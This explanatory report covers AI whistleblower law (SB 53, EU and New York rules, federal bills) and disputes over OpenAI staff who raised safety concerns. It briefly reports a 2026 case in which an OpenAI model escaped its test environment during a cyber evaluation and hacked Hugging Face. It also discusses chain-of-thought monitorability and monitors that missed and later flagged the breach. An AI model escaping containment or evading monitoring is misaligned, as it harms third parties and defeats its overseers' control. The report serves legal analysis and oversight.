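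A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows one of two things. One is that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety and transparency. The other is that its activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk." That term means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

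- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss.

SB 53 specifies little about how the channel should work. It requires a "reasonable internal process" that accepts anonymous reports, and the company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. An anonymous reporter therefore needs some way to receive messages. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so the company could send monthly updates for a year saying that the review continues. The law also doesn't require the recipient to be independent or have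 technical expertise.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Because the requirement covers "disclosures and responses," a bare count of reports probably wouldn't satisfy it. Sharing the contents gives the board more to question executives about, but it also spreads confidential details, and clues to the reporter's identity, among more people.

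If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it doesn't apply to that person, though nothing in the text forbids the company from showing it to him anyway. This exception requires an accusation, so if the researcher who noticed the skipped test reports only that her team ran out of time, the executive who approved the launch will receive her report in the ordinary quarterly round.

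### A tester, a contractor and an engineer

That researcher tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She might struggle to show that one missing test could lead to 50 deaths, but she may not need to, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework called for the test, skipping it violated state law, and she can report that violation.

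Even a colleague in an unrelated job would have some protection. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reasonably believes the law has been violated and reports it to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. SB 53 made that statute far more useful to AI staff by placing new legal duties on their employers, whose violations staff can report. For example, a frontier developer may no longer make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, which misrepresented the results of a dangerous cyberattack test, would now very likely be breaking the law.

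The weakness is that the company writes its own framework, so it can remove the test requirement, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and lawfully skip the test from then on.

Labs often hire contractors to attack a model in search of weaknesses or to evaluate its safety, but SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect only employees. A contractor therefore has no legal right to use the channel, and no claim under either law if the lab ends his contract because he complained. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court that he is an employee, but he would find out only after losing the work.

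The third case is an engineer who fears a smaller harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited an unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body.

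Whether SB 53 covers the engineer's report depends on how much damage she expected. A model that evades its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the escape could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If she expected a few million dollars of damage at one company, SB 53 would give her neither a right to the channel nor protection, unless the lab was also violating the law or its own framework. OpenAI's policy would cover her report and forbid retaliation, though AIWI found it uncertain whether employees could enforce such promises in court.

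LawAI lists other serious dangers that fall outside the definition. A risk of 49 deaths is too small. A risk of hundreds of deaths may not count if they would occur separately and at different times, because the harm must come from a single incident. A cyberattack of any size can also fall outside the definition if a human directs the model to carry it out.

### Good faith, reasonable cause and a $10,000 fine

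An employee needs only good faith to file a report through the channel. To have a claim if the company punishes her, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a catastrophic risk or a violation, which means she can be wrong but must have had sensible grounds. LawAI points out that if an employee honestly reports a danger on thin evidence, someone works out who she is, and the company retaliates, she has no claim under SB 53, even though she used the channel as the law intended.

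Confidentiality makes that gap more serious. Someone who has seen one alarming line in a log, but isn't allowed to see the full test results, may be sincerely worried without being able to show reasonable cause. A channel should be most useful to someone in this position, because the recipient can check the full results.

One argument for the stricter standard is that if sincerity were enough, a company could do nothing about an employee who repeatedly made baseless but sincere accusations against a colleague. This argument is stronger for reports to the government than for reports through a company's own channel, where confidential information stays inside the company and a mistaken report mostly takes up the recipient's time. California could have protected internal reports made in good faith and kept the stricter standard for external ones.

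An employee who does have reasonable cause gets considerable help in court. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This makes it harder for a manager to pass off retaliation as performance management. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

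The fine is trivial by comparison. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation, a limit set by section 1102.5 that SB 53 did not raise. For the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, this is 0.002% of annual revenue. A large developer that breaches its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the provision setting that penalty doesn't mention failing to provide a channel or punishing someone for using it. An employee's own lawsuit is therefore the more credible deterrent, though it requires an employee willing to sue.

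It is too early to tell how the attorney general will use these rules. The law exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, and the attorney general's first annual summary of them is not due until January 2027. Until then, the public has no official information on how many people have made reports or what happened to those reports.

### What Europe and New York do differently

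The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires less frequent contact with the reporter but sets a deadline for a substantive answer. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. An impartial person or department must follow up on the report. Public authorities that receive reports have the same deadlines, except that they can take six months to give feedback when the case justifies it. Member states put the Directive into their own law and can decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, so California is stricter there.

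The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work. LawAI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, so the Directive generally doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaches no rule.

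New York has no equivalent duty to create a channel, but section 740 of its Labor Law protects more people and more kinds of reports. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. According to LawAI, significant harm to even one person can qualify. Anyone reporting to a public body must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, but not if the danger is serious and imminent.

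| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Channel and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules | Large developers must provide an anonymous channel and monthly updates |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law | None |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Suspected violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None |
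| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with work-related knowledge | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Channel required at most employers with 50 or more workers; 7 days to acknowledge, 3 months to give feedback |

The engineer and the contractor would both be better off in New York. So why did California draw its lines so tightly?

In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that experts who work on AI models need stronger protection when they warn of risks, because the models are complex and opaque and nobody comprehensively regulates their development. In the final text, the Legislature added that it wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

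Concern for smaller companies explains the computing and revenue thresholds reasonably well, but not why an employee of a very large company should lose protection because she expects 40 deaths. LawAI says one advantage of restricting catastrophic-risk reports to covered employees is that they are the best placed to judge the risk. That is a fair reason to exclude the sales department, for example, but the law also excludes contractors who run the same tests as covered employees and are equally well placed to judge.

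### Taking secrets outside the company

An employee who takes confidential material to the authorities might lose her job, which is the risk the laws above address. The company might also sue her, or prosecutors might charge her, for revealing its secrets.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing if it is filed under seal. The immunity covers any individual, so contractors have it too. Employers are supposed to mention it in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, the employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from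 that employee in a later federal trade secret case.

Seeing a lawyer is often a sensible first step. An employee may not know whether what she has seen is illegal. A lawyer can assess the confidential details, tell her whether it is, and if so, pass the material to the right official.

The immunity has limits. It doesn't stop the company from firing her, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or safety nonprofits. Nor does it protect her if she accesses systems without authorization to get evidence, so describing a document she read in the course of her work is much safer than breaking into a restricted folder to copy one. And because the disclosure must concern a suspected violation of law, it isn't clear that the immunity would protect an employee who disclosed trade secrets to show that a legal model is dangerous.

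SB 53 partly fills that last gap. Since a large developer must now follow its own safety framework, an employee can report many dangers as suspected violations, and the immunity then applies. For a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 forbids a developer to enforce a contract that would prevent a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but it contains no trade secret immunity. If the facts suggest a plausible violation, she would be wise to build her report around it.

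Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no one whom the statement had silenced. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, as the AI labs then were, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

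The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on this rule. It can help an employee who believes her lab misled investors about the results of its safety tests, but it is little use to her if nobody misled investors, no matter how dangerous the model is.

### Who receives the report in California, and in Brussels

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general or to "a federal authority," which the law doesn't define. She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports of safety incidents, isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. Members of the public can report incidents to that office, and section 1102.5 would protect an employee who told it about a violation of law. But SB 53 would not clearly protect her if she told it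 about a catastrophic risk that broke no law, so she would do better to report that risk to the attorney general.

The attorney general can forward an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The rule is stricter for companies' confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to personnel with a specific need to know. An employee's report could easily contain more sensitive information than those summaries.

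An attorney general may lawfully read a warning about a lawful but dangerous model, but may not understand it and probably can't act on it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no one has broken the law, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. It urges both state offices to obtain specialized expertise.

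In Europe, the AI Office is better suited to AI safety concerns because it is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In November 2025, it opened an encrypted tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. The Whistleblower Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was scheduled to begin later, on August 2, 2026.

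The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Inadequate safety testing by a lab can therefore be a breach of law, which partly answers the objection that the Directive covers only complaints about breaches.

The Directive gives employees who disclose confidential material more protection than US law does. An employee who meets its conditions isn't liable for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also isn't liable for how she acquired the information, unless acquiring it was itself a crime.

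The Directive also protects her if she goes public after reporting to an authority that took no appropriate action within the deadline, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This partly meets the fourth principle of the 2024 open letter, though people can still disagree about whether an authority's action was appropriate.

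These rights may be little help to a researcher in San Francisco. She can fill in the AI Office's form, but the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a California court probably wouldn't apply those laws to her dismissal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act refers to federal, state and local officials, which presumably means American ones. Sending trade secrets to the AI Office is therefore riskier for her than sending them to California officials.

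### When the material is classified

A company can release its own trade secrets but not classified information, which only the government can declassify. Passing classified material to someone without clearance can be a crime, even if that person is the employee's lawyer or a state attorney general. The trade secret immunity doesn't cover this, because it doesn't limit liability for acts that other laws prohibit. The EU's Directive also doesn't change national rules on classified information.

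SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. An employee on a classified project needs a recipient who has the clearance and a need to know, such as the inspector general of the agency concerned. If she can describe the danger using only unclassified facts, she can still use the ordinary routes.

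A separate federal law also applies to labs that sell to the government, and it protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger. In 2026 the House took up a bill to protect these employees when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to the Congressional Record.

### The bills before Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on May 15, 2025, would forbid retaliation against AI workers who report violations of federal law related to AI, security lapses, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It wouldn't require companies to set up a reporting channel. The House version defines a security lapse as any failure that could allow someone to acquire the technology by theft or other means, so an employee could report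 poorly guarded model weights even if no one has stolen them.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect disclosures to recipients including Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and double the lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley supports the bill mainly because AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages people from approaching the federal government, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

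The engineer who expects a smaller harm would gain the most from this bill, because it has no 50-death threshold. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have worked under the same "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. The standard still excludes a general feeling that AI is moving too fast, but an employee doesn't have to estimate how many people might die.

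Sources differ on whether the bill already covers contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them among those the bill covers. Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

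Neither version had become law by early December. Grassley tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Legal 500 reported on November 5 that it was still pending. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote because Congress passes one every year. The amendment takes effect only if the defense bill's final text includes it. Legislators were still arguing over that text on December 1, with most of the attention on chip exports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

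A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, could leave AI workers with less protection than they have now. This discussion draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, combines federal oversight of AI developers with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls its lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. The draft protects only people who report a violation of federal law, and section 1102.5 already protects them in California, where most of the relevant employees live. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, instead praises the draft's whistleblower section for covering the whole industry and for giving employees rights they can't sign away. Those are real merits, but Bullock's objection matters more for AI safety, where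 the most worrying conduct may be legal.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* found no whistleblower protection in it, although Obernolte also sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the House. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential way for anyone, including employees, to report incidents to the Commerce Department, but it would not protect employees who report from losing their jobs.

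It would also displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 53 among the laws affected. The effect on SB 53's channel is hard to predict, because the channel is in a separate part of the statute. But much of SB 53's value to employees comes from the duties it places on developers, and if those duties were displaced, employees would have no violations of them to report. Section 1102.5 would still protect Californians who reported breaches of the new federal duties, though it wouldn't replace SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law.

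Lau and colleagues reported that by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

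## What happened when OpenAI staff went around their managers?

OpenAI staff have taken a serious concern past the chain of command in at least three publicly known cases. In 2023 the chief scientist gave three directors a memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors removed Altman, but he returned within a week. In 2024 OpenAI fired a researcher who had sent the board a memo about weak security. In 2026 it fired three safety researchers who had been pressing executives, a director and outside experts to keep AI models easy to monitor. OpenAI accused all four researchers of mishandling information, but the researchers said they were fired because of their safety work.

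The evidence is much better for 2023, because the chief scientist later answered lawyers' questions under oath. The public evidence about the dismissals is mainly the researchers' later accounts and some short statements from OpenAI.

### The memo to the independent directors

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist and a board member. He testified on October 1, 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He said this hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He was testifying in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against Altman and others (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

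Sutskever took his complaints to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that his approach was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. She said there was no single cause and described a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

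Sutskever sent the Altman memo to the three directors using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." Asked why he hadn't sent it to the full board, he said only that his discussions had been with the independent directors. Another obvious, practical reason is that Altman and Brockman both sat on the board.

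The memo's weak point was its evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever didn't check her information with the other people involved. For example, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the DSB, which reviewed models' safety before release. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said he had never asked Kwon about it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model in dispute, had gone through the DSB, and he realized in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman wanted it to.

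This allegation is a lot like the researcher's report of a skipped test. Someone with access could probably have established the main facts in an afternoon.

Sutskever also included a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for feedback she had given. If he was right, other executives had good reason not to confront Altman directly. Diane Yoon, a colleague, was an obvious witness because she had attended meetings between Altman and Murati, but Sutskever didn't speak to her and recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so.

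None of this makes the accusations false. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no. He said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation." That is a good rule for anyone who receives a report. He had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether the directors had followed up. Any interview might have alerted Altman, so the need for secrecy probably made the memo harder to check.

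Sutskever's testimony about this seems fairly credible. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him reasons to go easy on it. But he stood by his criticism of Altman, and he admitted things that made his own memo look careless.

### Why the directors' decision didn't last

In November 2023, the directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, but according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Altman returned within the week, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Sutskever later said he regretted his role.

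He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Secrecy may have hurt the directors too. Sutskever had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI, except possibly Murati, so very few of the employees who signed the letter could have read the case against Altman. The memo might not have persuaded them, since the executives were warning that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. But directors who mean to act on a confidential report against a popular chief executive need some version of the evidence they can show staff.

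The directors who took over hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board after the investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Much of what Sutskever alleged could still be true, because a board can disapprove of someone's conduct and still decide to keep him.

According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators. If so, employees who had seen something damaging would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, because their evidence would be about a chief executive who was back in charge of the company.

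### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By his account, which the blogger thezvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board.

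Aschenbrenner says HR then told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. Before OpenAI fired him, interviewers asked about his views on safety and security and about his team's loyalty to the company. He says the company told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. The main official reason was a leak, which involved a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier.

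In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it wasn't clear what information the company meant. In July 2024, OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. In 2026, its leaders wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

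Both sides agree that OpenAI accused him of leaking and that he had raised security concerns, but they disagree about whether the memo affected the decision.

By Aschenbrenner's account, the leak gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him, and the memo made the punishment worse. This would matter a great deal under a law like SB 53, which wasn't in force at the time, because the company must justify a dismissal if a protected report was even part of the reason for it. The remark he attributes to OpenAI would be strong evidence for him if he could prove that someone made it.

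The HR warning, if Aschenbrenner describes it accurately, is the most troubling part of the case. The board oversees the whole company, so it's hard to think of a security secret that an employee should be punished for showing to directors. OpenAI might have had a narrower complaint, such as that he sent a sensitive document insecurely or was needlessly abrasive, and he has conceded that he could have been more diplomatic. But a company with that kind of complaint should tell the employee how to reach the board properly.

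In June 2024, about two months after the dismissal, OpenAI told reporters that it had an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline might not have helped Aschenbrenner much, since he was willing to be identified. A committee that openly invited such reports could have helped more, because HR would have found it awkward to warn someone for writing to it.

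Internal politics may also have played a part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Silicon described him as an ally of Sutskever, and Transformer noted that he apparently didn't sign the letter demanding Altman's return. Either could have made him unpopular with management, but neither is evidence of why OpenAI fired him. Even less is known about Izmailov's case.

### What the three researchers were worried about in 2026

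Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read it to find out what a model is planning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that labs should preserve the ability to do this. Jasmine Wang, later a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author.

By the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason longer while writing down less. An employee who thought one of these designs was dangerous couldn't fully explain their concern to outsiders without revealing a trade secret.

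The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article that ran in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni started by openly posting a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI gave him permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without the company's secrets.

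Korbak was working with outsiders for a different reason. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for a limited inquiry by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI allowed the inquiry after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyze the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

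So Balesni and Korbak had some kind of approval for their outside contacts. The dispute centers on how much that approval covered.

### From a suspected leak to three dismissals

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

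OpenAI's security team called in several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Journal broke the news on October 1.

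Each researcher reports hearing a different reason:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that he got no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni says that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, as Huo reported, and he denies doing so.
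- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI's public explanation doesn't match any of these very well. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations by the three, and it didn't link the dismissals to their communication with METR. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's email access itself. She also said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

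On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source for The Information's article. They said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with directors and top executives, and "within the working norms of the time," according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, keep its models easy to monitor, and let its researchers go on talking to outside experts, but their recommendations did not include getting their jobs back.

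OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They also said they agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, should keep its models easy to monitor.

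### Whose account is more convincing?

Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, though some arguments on each side are better than others.

OpenAI had good reason to investigate, because someone may have given a reporter details of one of its most closely guarded designs. The company couldn't ignore that just because the people it suspected worked on safety. Its published policy also lists using unauthorized communication channels as misconduct. If staff weren't allowed to use Signal for work, the researchers who used it that way probably broke a rule.

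But breaking that rule wouldn't normally explain three simultaneous dismissals, and OpenAI says there was more to them. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Firing three outspoken critics for using them would look selective if many other OpenAI employees did the same without being punished, but would be much easier to defend if the three used them to discuss secret model designs. It's impossible to tell from the deleted messages which happened, because deletion would have hidden a leak and may also have destroyed evidence that would clear the researchers.

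OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. This is a fair reason not to publish its findings, especially if doing so would reveal the secret it was trying to protect, but it doesn't justify withholding them from the people it dismissed. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled, and OpenAI could have given them one in confidence.

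Koch and two co-authors (2026) wrote in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. But a company can agree to let an evaluator see certain records without allowing its staff to share anything else they like through any app. The researchers can still reasonably object that OpenAI made one of them its contact with METR and then, by his account, fired him over that contact without identifying any message that broke the rules.

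The dismissals could also discourage people who did nothing wrong. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in that claim, and nobody has published a survey that could test it. It's still quite plausible, because staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs and don't know exactly what to avoid.

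### What has happened since

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

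The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers criticized the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The House Democrats also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

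Those two employees seem to have raised the problem in the ordinary way, as OpenAI's policy prefers, and they were probably right about it. Constantin reported that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easier test than real life because the engineers who built the monitors already knew about the attack, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given OpenAI time to step in.

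### Did the right people receive these concerns?

Anyone who receives a concern should be allowed to see the confidential material, able to understand it, powerful enough to act, and not implicated in the problem. The table applies these four tests to the people who received, or were supposed to receive, each concern.

| Recipient | Allowed to see it? | Able to assess it? | Able to act? | Not implicated? |
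|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: three independent directors | Yes | Yes, if they interviewed witnesses | Formally, but staff forced a reversal | Mostly |
| 2024: the board, on security | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| 2026: executives warned about monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2026: the chief scientist and a senior executive, on model designs | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| 2026: the board member Balesni approached | Probably | Unknown | Only with other directors | Probably |
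| 2026: Greenblatt and METR | Only in part | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2026: the board and its Safety and Security Committee, after the dismissals | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

The independent directors in 2023 get only a "mostly" because at least one of them had her own dispute with Altman. According to Transformer, the directors reportedly believed Altman had misled one of them into thinking McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever testified that he himself had once supported Toner's removal. An outside investigator would have been harder to dismiss as partisan, though the dispute doesn't make Toner's judgment wrong.

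In 2026 the executives could see the evidence, understand it and change course, but they were also responsible for the launch schedule and research plans that the employees were questioning. Greenblatt and METR were independent and knew the subject well, but they could see only what OpenAI let them see and had no authority over the company. A director is the obvious person to combine independence with access and authority. Balesni says he found one, but the public doesn't know what the director did next.

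The researchers addressed their October letter to the right bodies as well. But the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders, who are part of the management the researchers were complaining about. The Safety and Security Committee may have looked into the dismissals privately. If it did, OpenAI could have told staff so with very little downside, and that might have reassured some of them.

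### Which failures belong to the channel?

The 2023 case was largely a failure of the channel. Sutskever found suitable recipients only because he sat on the board with them and had waited for its membership to change, neither of which an ordinary researcher could have done. Once the directors had his memo, they seem to have had no set procedure for checking it without alerting its subject, or for protecting the people who might confirm it.

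The warning about monitoring exposed a different weakness in the channel. The employees reached people with the power to fix the problem, but those people had a deadline to meet, and it seems that nobody without a deadline had to review their decision. Under OpenAI's current policy, the two employees could then have gone to Compliance, but Compliance might have closed the matter on the grounds that the right executives had already made an informed decision.

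If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI retaliated against him even though he took his concerns to the right recipient. No rewording of the confidentiality rules would have prevented that.

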